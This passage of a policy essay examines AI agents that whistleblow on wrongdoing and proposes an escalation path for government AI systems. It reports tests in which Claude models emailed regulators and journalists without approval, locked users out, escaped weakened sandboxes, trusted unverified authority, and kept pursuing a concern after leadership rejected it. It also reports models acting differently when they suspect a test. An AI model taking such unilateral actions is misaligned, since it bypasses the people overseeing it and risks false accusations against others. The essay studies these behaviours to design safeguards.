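The model wrote to nobody at the company. A company lawyer with the same evidence would ordinarily have gone first to the executives' superiors and then to the board. Because patients were in danger, the confidentiality exception for preventing deaths might have allowed her to contact a regulator sooner, but copying ProPublica would have been much harder to justify.

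The researchers had encouraged the model to act this way. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, they told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. In other tests of this kind, the model also locked users out of computer systems and sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Subtler prompts produced similar but somewhat less extreme behavior.

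Anthropic has stressed that the whistleblowing appeared only in tests where the model had broad access to tools and special instructions to take initiative. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agency could write such instructions without intending anything unusual. The prompt in the drug company test listed integrity, transparency and public welfare as the model's values, and many agencies would list the same ones.

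Anthropic thought this kind of whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle but could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

The company compared its models by having another AI model act as an auditor. The auditor invented situations, played the user, supplied fictional tools and could rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A classifier searched 414 transcripts per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, or about one in seven, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4.

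These counts cover all kinds of drastic action, not just whistleblowing. They don't estimate how often the model would take such action at work, because the auditor was trying to provoke it. Anthropic described its choice of auditor instructions as largely arbitrary and considered the scores informative mainly for comparing models.

### What raises and lowers the rate

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the behavior more systematically, testing models from several families on a set of staged misconduct scenarios called WhistleBench. The rate of whistleblowing varied widely between families. It fell when the agent had a more complex task and rose substantially when the system prompt nudged the agent to act morally.

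The effect of the system prompt matters most for a government agency, because whoever writes the prompt can make whistleblowing more or less likely, and in the grants case that person may work for the administrator. The effect of task complexity suggests that an agent working through thousands of applications would be less likely to raise a concern than one answering a single question, even though it has more chances to notice a pattern.

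The rate also fell when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it obvious things to do other than report. This suggests that an agent with a legitimate course of action is less likely to contact people on its own initiative. But a lower rate is not necessarily better, since the agent may have finished its work and told nobody.

The definition of whistleblowing also affects the rate. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agrawal's team counted an attempt whenever an agent emailed a government official, a media contact or an internal authority without the user's approval or knowledge, or saved incriminating correspondence to an unsanctioned place in the file system. A message to the general counsel therefore counts the same as a message to a newspaper, although ethics rules may require a lawyer to report to the general counsel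 and punish a lawyer who goes to the press. The combined rate does not show whether an agent would report up or out.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic has continued to measure whistleblowing but has published less detail about it. The audit in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is about ten times as large as in 2025, with about 4,100 sessions per model based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and a variant of it trained only to be helpful act as investigators. Mythos 5 also judges each session on several dozen dimensions, including whistleblowing, which Anthropic defines as "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing."

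Anthropic charts the whistleblowing scores but does not discuss them in the accompanying text, which covers other behavior, such as bypassing steps that need human approval. Each score is an average over all the sessions, many of which contain no wrongdoing to report. So even an exact score would not show how often a model writes to a regulator after discovering fraud, and it could not be compared with the 58 transcripts from 2025.

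Another result from the same audit is more directly relevant to the grants case. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to treat an unverifiable claim of authority as verified. If the administrator said that the Attorney General had approved the refusals, a lawyer could ask to see the opinion or call the Justice Department. A model that accepts such claims too easily would write the letters without checking.

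Anthropic also ran a public honesty test on 904 prompts, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview because it had become more willing to follow system prompts asking for false statements it considered low in harm, such as that the moon landing was faked. A letter wrongly denying an applicant a grant is much more harmful, but the agent would have to recognize this before it refused to write one.

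The audit's scenarios include some abuses of government power. One measure records whether a model willingly helps with election tampering, planning a coup or politically motivated surveillance, but not whether it reports the request to anyone.

More recent releases appear to stay within their limits better. Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that this model achieved its best audit scores to date and is much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. In most of the more than 1,800 scenarios, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in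 3.1 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

An agent that respects its boundaries is presumably less likely to email a regulator without permission, which is an improvement for an agency worried about leaks. But the figures do not measure whether the agent would use an authorized channel if it had one, and the published results include no separate whistleblowing rate for these newer models.

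### Clear evidence and a simulated employer

No published test seems to put an agent inside a government agency whose officials are breaking the law. In the drug company test, the model worked for a private business, and outside regulators had an obvious interest in the evidence. In an agency, the obvious recipient of the evidence might be an inspector general, who is part of the agency, or the Attorney General, who may already have approved the conduct. The public results also cover Anthropic's general models, not Claude Gov.

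The evidence in the drug company test was also unusually clear. The files included a memorandum on how to manipulate the data and board minutes approving the false report. Most people who suspect wrongdoing have much less to go on. Even Wadler's sales documents did not convince the outside investigators, and Tamm had only a suspicion.

A test with conclusive evidence measures whether an agent will act on wrongdoing it has recognized, not how accurately it recognizes wrongdoing. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to include scenarios where the suspicious conduct turns out to be lawful, and count false accusations as well as missed violations. They would also need cases where competent lawyers disagree, since an official may have an Office of Legal Counsel opinion in his favor.

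Anthropic says its 2026 audit also has limited coverage of very long tasks, only approximates situations where several AI agents work together, and consists mostly of sessions in English. The first two gaps are the most serious for agencies, because an agent might process grants for months, receive its instructions from other agents and never see the administrator's order itself.

### Models that suspect a test

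A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would at work. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5.2, mentioned suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looks for this by giving an AI investigator tools to interpret the model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the suspicion appears to have affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

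cheema, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic reports how often the suspicion occurs but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behavior. This is a fair criticism. If a suspicious model merely behaves a little more carefully, the audit is still useful. If it suppresses something it would do in real use, the audit could be seriously misleading.

Some older evidence bears on the direction of the effect. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion modestly increased some misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and other misuse. On this evidence, an agent in a real agency may be somewhat more willing to write the false letters than the tests suggest.

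Anthropic's analysis of an early version of Mythos 5.1 shows that a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always improve its behavior. In some transcripts the model appeared to believe it was in a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others it appeared to believe the situation was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. These transcripts came mostly from cases that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, so they do not show how common either pattern is.

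A model that suspects a test could become more or less likely to blow the whistle. It might not contact outsiders because its developer's written rules prohibit it, or it might contact them more readily because it believes a false accusation would hurt no real person. Researchers would have to measure this effect separately, because the results on misuse are a poor guide to it.

### Auditors before whistleblowers

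In a position paper presented at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2026, Slavkovik and her colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, though they describe their proposal as closer to auditing. They say developers currently design machines that follow rules without any awareness that their actions might be illegal or unethical. Engineers would first have to build agents that understand which norms apply to them.

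The drug company test shows that a model can recognize obvious fraud and treat it as a reason to act, but this is only part of what the position paper requires. Slavkovik's team defines whistleblowing partly by the duty of secrecy that it breaks. The model's email described the fraud in detail but did not mention any duty to the company or explain why the fraud outweighed that duty. A lawyer deciding whether to disclose a client's secrets has to weigh the two.

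Slavkovik and colleagues criticize Agrawal's team for reducing whistleblowing to the sending of information outside a conversation. They propose that an institution, which could consist of people or software, should decide whether a report deserves protection. An agent's report would have to meet these conditions:

- the agent had privileged access to the information, and disclosing it breaches a duty of secrecy;
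- the report makes a serious allegation against the organization that made or deployed the agent;
- the allegation is coherent and reliable evidence does not contradict it;
- the agent used an authorized channel, beginning with internal compliance unless the case is urgent.

In an urgent case, the agent could go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator. Other cases could move up if internal compliance failed to act within set limits. The institution would give the agent a pseudonym and log every attempt to look up its identity. It would treat any other disclosure of secrets through a reporting channel as unauthorized and impose a sanction. Opus 4's email might have qualified as urgent, but this ladder does not include news organizations.

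The paper limits the scheme to reports about the organization to avoid what it calls "random snitching." It treats a report about the agent's user as a question of exceptions to confidentiality. One example is a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. The paper sensibly favors very strong protection for privacy at home.

The distinction between the user and the organization is harder to apply in a federal agency. The administrator who tells an AI agent to write false letters is its user, but he also runs the organization that deployed it. The agent's report could receive protection if he counts as the organization, but it falls outside the scheme if he counts only as the user. The position paper does not settle which he is. Rule 1.13 is clearer for lawyers because it treats the administrator as a constituent, not as the client.

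## What an escalation path for a government AI system would need

Federal agencies could likewise treat the official who instructs an AI agent as someone who speaks for the agency only within limits, but they would then have to decide what the agent should do when the official exceeds them. No statute or ethics rule prescribes an escalation path for AI systems. The rules for government lawyers, and the disputes in which those rules worked or failed, support most of the steps such a path would need. Applying them to software is always an inference, and a few steps have no precedent even among lawyers.

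Suppose an agency pays disability benefits. Rejected claimants have sued, and the judge has ordered the agency to preserve every rejected claim file until the case ends. An AI agent manages the agency's records. The deputy administrator in charge of claims tells it to delete all rejected files more than three years old, and the agent finds that the judge's order covers about 4,000 of them.

The deputy may have an innocent explanation. The judge may have changed the order last week, the agency's litigators may hold copies, or the deputy may be following a routine schedule, unaware of the lawsuit. He may also be destroying evidence, and the agent can't tell which from the instruction alone.

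### Whom the agent works for

The agent's contract and standing instructions should name the agency as its client and state that the deputy speaks for the agency only on its lawful business. The District of Columbia's Rule 1.6(k) and the Army's Rule 1.13 both support naming a client in advance. Mora had to ask the Secretary of the Navy before he took his objection to the Defense Department's general counsel, and a written definition would spare the agent that step. For an agency inside a larger one, the Army's choice to name the whole department as the client is the better model, because a report to the department's lawyers then stays within the client.

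An AI system, unlike a lawyer, has a developer. Slavkovik and colleagues observe that an AI agent has at least two masters, since its developer can inspect and modify its inner workings while its user can only watch and adjust its behavior. Anthropic, for example, treats its constitution as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave. The contract should therefore provide that the developer is not the client either. The developer may decide what its model will refuse to do, but a message to the developer about the deputy would be reporting out.

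### How sure the agent must be

The Model Rule applies only when a lawyer knows of a violation that is likely to cause substantial injury. An AI agent will seldom know that a violation has occurred, and it would have to predict how a judge would punish the agency to apply the injury test. The Army dropped the injury condition, and section 535(b) makes even an allegation of an official's crime reportable. These rules support a low threshold for raising a concern inside the agency. Nothing in them supports letting an AI agent send a suspicion outside the government, and simple arithmetic suggests that it should not be allowed to.

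In a hypothetical month, AI agents across the government receive 1,000,000 instructions, of which 100 are unlawful. The agents report 90 percent of the unlawful instructions and mistakenly report 0.1 percent of the lawful ones. That produces 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the reports are correct.

Catching all 100 unlawful instructions would raise that share only to 9 percent, because lawful instructions outnumber unlawful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Reducing the false alarms has a much larger effect:

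| Lawful instructions wrongly flagged | False reports | True reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

If every report went straight to a regulator or a newspaper, about 1,000 lawful instructions would lead to public accusations, and the recipients would soon stop reading. Suppose instead that agency lawyers reviewed the reports first and confirmed 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. They would pass on 81 true reports and 50 false ones, so about 62 percent of the reports they passed on would be true. At half an hour per report, the reviews would take 545 hours, or a little over three lawyers working full time for the month. The lawyers would also reject nine true reports, in addition to the ten violations that the agents missed, so the agency should keep the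 rejected reports where someone else can look at them later.

The real rates are unknown and will vary with the kind of instruction. An order to delete files a judge has protected is far more likely to be unlawful than an order to reformat a spreadsheet. If one in ten of these deletion orders were unlawful, and the agent caught 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the lawful ones, half its reports would be correct. A path that began with a few well-defined situations would therefore give reviewers a much higher share of correct reports than one that covered every law.

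The errors would also come in clusters, since a thousand agents built on the same model may misread the same regulation in the same way. One lawyer could then dismiss hundreds of false reports together, but if she had misread the regulation herself, she would wrongly dismiss hundreds of valid reports.

### Asking the deputy, and holding the files

The agent should first ask the deputy a question, such as whether the judge has changed the order. A lawyer may begin the same way, and under the D.C. Bar's comments on confidentiality she should, where practicable, try to persuade the client to act before she discloses anything. Asking takes little effort and would resolve many of the thousand false alarms before a lawyer had to read them.

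The agent should check the answer rather than simply accept it, as Mythos 5.1 was inclined to do with claims of authority. If the deputy replies that the judge lifted the order, the agent can check the court's docket or, if it has no access, ask the agency's litigators.

Questioning a guilty official also warns them, so a lawyer may skip this step in an urgent case. The agent has a better option because it manages the records and can lock the 4,000 files before asking.

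The cases show why a refusal alone would not be enough. Bove found other lawyers to sign the motion that Sassoon refused to file. If the agent only refused, the deputy could delete the files himself or instruct another agent to do it. An objection can also succeed too late. Rumsfeld's approval stayed in force for four weeks after Mora first heard of the interrogations.

But no case gives a subordinate the power to stop an official's act. Army lawyers must rely on a commander to cancel an order, and even Comey chose not to order the FBI out of the surveillance program. A pause that the agent imposes by itself is therefore the least supported step on the path. The agency should limit it to the disputed act, so the deputy can still delete every file outside the order, and have it lapse after a few days unless a lawyer extends it.

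A pause should also apply only where waiting does little harm. Keeping 4,000 files for another week does almost no harm, while deleting them is permanent. But a pause on benefit payments could leave claimants without rent money, and a pause during a military operation could get people killed, which is what the Pentagon feared from Claude. In such cases, the agent should decline to help and report its reason, but leave people free to proceed.

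### Lawyers outside the deputy's office

If the deputy insists, the report should go to a lawyer who does not work for him. In the Army, the technical chain serves this purpose. In the benefits agency, the report would go to a duty lawyer in the general counsel's office, then to the general counsel. The Chief AI Officer could receive a copy to help with technical faults, but should not decide whether the deletion is lawful.

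The lawyers need a deadline. Bondi apparently never answered Sassoon, and Mora waited weeks for Haynes. Congress has set deadlines for complaints from intelligence employees who want to inform it of an urgent problem. Under section 416 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether such a complaint appears credible, and must tell the employee about each step within three days. Two weeks would be too long for a threatened deletion, but the lawyers should also have a fixed time limit. If they do not answer in time, the report should move to the next recipient automatically.

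### When the head of the agency is involved

No one should decide what happens to a report that accuses them, as Bove did with Sassoon's complaint. Under the D.C. Bar's comments to Rule 1.13, the law may sometimes give an organization's highest authority to someone other than its usual governing body, such as a company's independent directors. Section 416 goes further by requiring the inspector general to send the complaint to the Director of National Intelligence instead of the agency head if the agency head has a conflict. For defense agencies, the inspector general must also send it to the Secretary of Defense.

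For the benefits agency, Congress has already chosen a recipient for the report. Section 3106 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the head of an agency to notify the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, of any "actual, impending, or threatened" unlawful destruction of the agency's records. If the head does not act within a reasonable time, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to start legal action and tell Congress about the request. Since 2014, the Archivist has had the same duty when the agency head "is participating in, or believed to be participating in" the destruction.

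So the lawyer who receives the agent's report should tell the administrator, who must then notify the Archivist. An administrator who supports the deletion and stays silent would break this statute as well as defy the judge. The section does not specify who should inform the Archivist in that case. A written path could direct the general counsel to do so, although that would go beyond what Congress wrote.

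The reporting paths in sections 3106 and 535(b) both end with the Attorney General, and neither section names a substitute if the Attorney General is implicated. In that case, an inspector general can still investigate and inform Congress, and the judge who issued the order can still enforce it. The agent should not write to the judge directly. The Justice Department lawyers who represent the agency in the lawsuit have a duty of candor, so if they have assured the judge that the files are safe, the agency's lawyers should promptly tell them that the files may not be.

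### What the report may contain

Claim files contain medical histories, so an agent that tried to prevent a records violation by attaching 4,000 files to an email would create a serious privacy problem. The D.C. Bar's comments provide that a disclosure against the client's interest should go no further than the lawyer reasonably believes necessary. The Department of the Army also wants its lawyers to limit, where practicable, what they disclose to people outside the chain of command or supervision of the unit involved. The agent's report should therefore consist of the instruction, the time, the deputy's answer, the judge's order and a list of file numbers. A reviewer who needs to see a file can open it under the usual controls.

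Classified work needs more preparation. Secrecy kept Tamm's superiors from answering his questions and stopped OPR's first inquiry into the same program. An agent's report about a classified instruction would have to stay on the classified system, where only people with access could read it. The agency should therefore give at least one lawyer and one investigator outside the program's chain of command access to that system before any agent starts work there. No existing rule requires this. Without this access, the officials running the program could also decide whether anyone reads a report about it.

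### A record and a system that the deputy cannot change

In this example the suspect controls the agency's files, so he might delete the report too. Radack's emails about Lindh show that records of unwelcome advice can go missing. The agent's report, the deputy's answer and the lawyers' reasons should go automatically to storage that the inspector general controls and nobody in the deputy's chain can edit. Such records may become public, as the drafts from Sassoon's office did. The agency should also keep records of false alarms, to correct the agent and to clear the officials it wrongly suspected, but it should seal those officials' names.

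Removing a troublesome lawyer at least attracts attention, as Hegseth's dismissals did. In an afternoon, an agency could edit an AI agent's standing instructions or switch to another model to stop the reports, and people outside might never notice. Section 407 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code would not prevent this, because its ban on reprisals covers personnel actions against employees.

A duty to give notice of changes to the system would work better than a ban on them, since an agent that produces a thousand false reports a month needs fixing and developers replace their models often. Before the agency changed how an agent reports, it would tell the inspector general why and run the old and new versions on the same test instructions, including the disputed one. The inspector general would then know if the new version deleted the protected files without asking a question. This proposal is new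 and borrows only the idea of notice from the law on removing a Judge Advocate General early. It is meant to protect the agency's ability to learn of violations, so it does not depend on whether an AI system has interests of its own.

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the access an evaluator needs to check a model for hidden loyalties would also let the evaluator shape the model. The inspector general's testers should therefore be able to run the agent but not alter it.

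Slavkovik and colleagues raise the neglected question of whether whistleblower law protects engineers who build reporting into a system. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but they doubt that it covers someone who delegates the reporting to software. The federal whistleblower statute has a similar gap, because it protects disclosures, and setting up a channel for future disclosures may not count as a disclosure.

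### One instruction under three sets of rules

If the general counsel's lawyers are members of the D.C. Bar, their client is the agency. The judge could fine the agency or assume that the missing files would have helped the claimants, so the condition of substantial injury is probably met. The duty lawyer must refer the matter to the general counsel and, if necessary, to the administrator. If the administrator backs the deputy, the lawyer can go further only under an exception in Rule 1.6. The crime-fraud exception might apply if the agency had used its lawyers to assure the judge that the files were safe, because the claimants could lose money. Otherwise, the inspector general is her safest outside reader.

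The District's confidentiality rule also bears on how a lawyer sets up such an agent, because Rule 1.6(f) requires her to take reasonable care to prevent others "whose services are utilized by the lawyer" from revealing the client's confidences. A lawyer who let an agent email reporters would have a hard time arguing that this duty did not apply, even though the drafters were presumably thinking of secretaries and consultants.

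If the agent worked in an Army office that handles soldiers' disability claims, the office's lawyer would not need to consider whether the deletion would injure the Army. She could work through the Army's five measures, and lawyers above her could take the matter to the Secretary. The Army's ethics rules cover paralegals, interns and other nonlawyers in its legal offices, but they cannot easily cover software. This route gives the agent's report the most chances of reaching someone who can overrule the official, but it has no clear step outside the Army.

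The inspector general's route starts outside the chain of command. Section 407 allows an inspector general to receive complaints "from an employee," and an AI agent is not an employee, so someone in the agency must submit the agent's report, or the agency must give the inspector general standing access to the reports. The inspector general cannot order the deputy to stop. But under section 404, the inspector general must send any formal recommendation to the administrator and the responsible congressional committees, and must post the final version online within three days. The inspector general's regular reports to Congress must also describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the office's independence.

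Reporting to the inspector general is the only one of the three routes that reliably informs Congress, but it is slow. The administrator has seven days to forward even a report of a flagrant problem, and the deputy could delete the files in minutes. If every report went to the inspector general first, false alarms would also overwhelm the staff. The three routes work better together. The agent holds the files, the lawyers review the report, and the inspector general keeps a sealed copy to open if the deadline passes or the report implicates the administrator.

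### Who should write the rules

Agencies could adopt most of these steps now by internal order and contract. They know their own records and lawyers, and could correct a bad rule quickly. But the administrator would then write the procedure for complaints about their own conduct, and could withdraw it if it became inconvenient.

Only a model's developer can train it well to ask questions, use the channel an agency provides and contact nobody else. But the developer should not choose who receives the model's reports, since it is not accountable to voters and may not know what its model is doing inside the government. Its incentives are also doubtful now that the D.C. Circuit has counted a model's refusals as evidence of risk.

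That leaves Congress to settle the outside recipients, the protected record and the notice of changes, which neither the agency head nor the developer should control. Congress has already written similar provisions into the statutes on inspectors general and federal records. It could make these three requirements a condition of funding for AI agents, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest for law-following AI. Each agency would still name its own duty lawyers and set the deadlines.

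### Objections

#### The President's control

An escalation path that lets software stop an official from carrying out the President's policy and then inform Congress seems to take power from the person voters chose. It is also in tension with Executive Order 14215, and it goes further than the duty to refuse that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose.

The path leaves every decision to people. The lawyers, the administrator or the President can end the hold if they sign a written reason. Section 3106 already requires the Archivist, an executive official, to tell Congress about some threats to records. The benefits case is easy, however, because a judge's order binds the agency whatever the Attorney General thinks of it. The Justice Department can appeal the order or ask the judge to change it.

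The objection is much stronger when the dispute is only about what a statute means and OLC has already answered the question. The executive branch's lawyers would then have to close the agent's report, just as they reportedly overruled Meagher. The escalation path could add little beyond a record of the agent's objection, and it would not settle whether the agent should carry out the instruction.

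#### No license, and nobody to hold responsible

Rule 1.13 gives lawyers discretion because they have training and a reputation to lose. But nobody can disbar an AI agent, and its developer may be unable to explain why it flagged one instruction and ignored another.

This is a good reason not to let an agent decide whom to accuse, but a weaker reason to forbid it to tell a lawyer what it found. Once the lawyer has the report and has checked the judge's order, she may know of the violation, and then Rule 1.13 puts the duty on her. But if only about one report in twelve is true, she may start closing them out of habit. The inspector general could test for this by occasionally inserting a report of a known violation and seeing whether the lawyers confirm it.

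#### Planted evidence

Someone who wanted to embarrass the deputy could put a forged court order in the agency's files and wait for the agent to find it. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract privileged information. Both attacks are much harder against an agent that checks orders with the court, sends file numbers rather than files, and can write only to a fixed list of recipients.

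The hold needs a separate safeguard, because an attacker who could trigger holds at will might freeze an agency's work. The agency should cap how much one agent can lock without a lawyer's approval and treat a sudden run of holds as a possible attack.

#### Officials who stop asking

Judge Tatel's worry about Presidents and their lawyers applies here too. Officials may stop using an AI system that reports them, or switch to one that doesn't. That would be a loss, because a deputy who asks an AI system whether he may delete some files is doing what a careful official should.

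The path should therefore cover instructions to act but not requests for advice. If the deputy asks whether the order covers the old files, the agent should answer him and report nothing. If he then orders the deletion anyway, he loses the claim to confidentiality he had when asking for advice. The agency should tell its officials this before they start using the system, as Lloyd Cutler thought White House lawyers should warn the people they questioned. It should also apply the path to every agent that can change its records, so that an official can't avoid being reported by switching to another agent.

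#### Agents that go too far

Recent tests give the most direct reason for doubt. In a simulation that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described in July, Claude raised a concern with its organization's leadership. A simulated version of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge an apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said that even if the motives were ethical, this was "clearly an example of AI out of control." Anthropic noted that the incidents were not real but called the behavior clearly misaligned.

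Claude had reported up, received an answer from the top, and carried on. So having a legitimate channel does not guarantee that an agent will stop after exhausting it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk (2026)* considers government more broadly and treats AI models as potential insiders who, like some employees, misuse authorized access. In research settings, models have covertly expanded their own access, which would be dangerous in a system that could lock an agency's records.

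These findings support giving the agent a narrow escalation path rather than none, because an agent without an approved channel can still find an unapproved one, as Opus 4 did in the drug company test. But the agency should enforce the limits technically as well as in writing. The agent should have no means of contacting outsiders, and if it can place a hold, it should not be able to extend the hold or change who can lift it. Before deployment, testers should also measure what the agent does after a lawyer tells it that it is wrong, because an agent that won't accept that answer isn't ready for the job.

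The simulation also supports the other side of the argument, because the person who rejected the evidence led the organization it concerned, and a lawyer in Claude's place might reasonably have distrusted his answer. The path sends the report to a recipient outside his control, so the agent never has to judge whether he acted in good faith.

#### Recipients who will not act

All of this depends on the recipients. The administration has already dismissed inspectors general and the head of OPR, and the Archivist also works in the executive branch. Officials can also refuse to cooperate with an auditor in the legislative branch. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the Office of Personnel Management refused outright to explain itself to the Government Accountability Office. Cato lists remedies Congress still has, including subpoenas, conditions on spending and lawsuits,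 but doubts that the present House majority will use them against the President.

Sending each serious report to two recipients who answer to different people would make capture harder, and the automatic deadlines would prevent either recipient from quietly failing to act on it. Neither measure would help if the Attorney General, the inspector general and the majority in Congress all preferred not to know. The claimants would then depend on the judge, who already has the case and can ask where the files are. The agency will still have them if the hold has worked.
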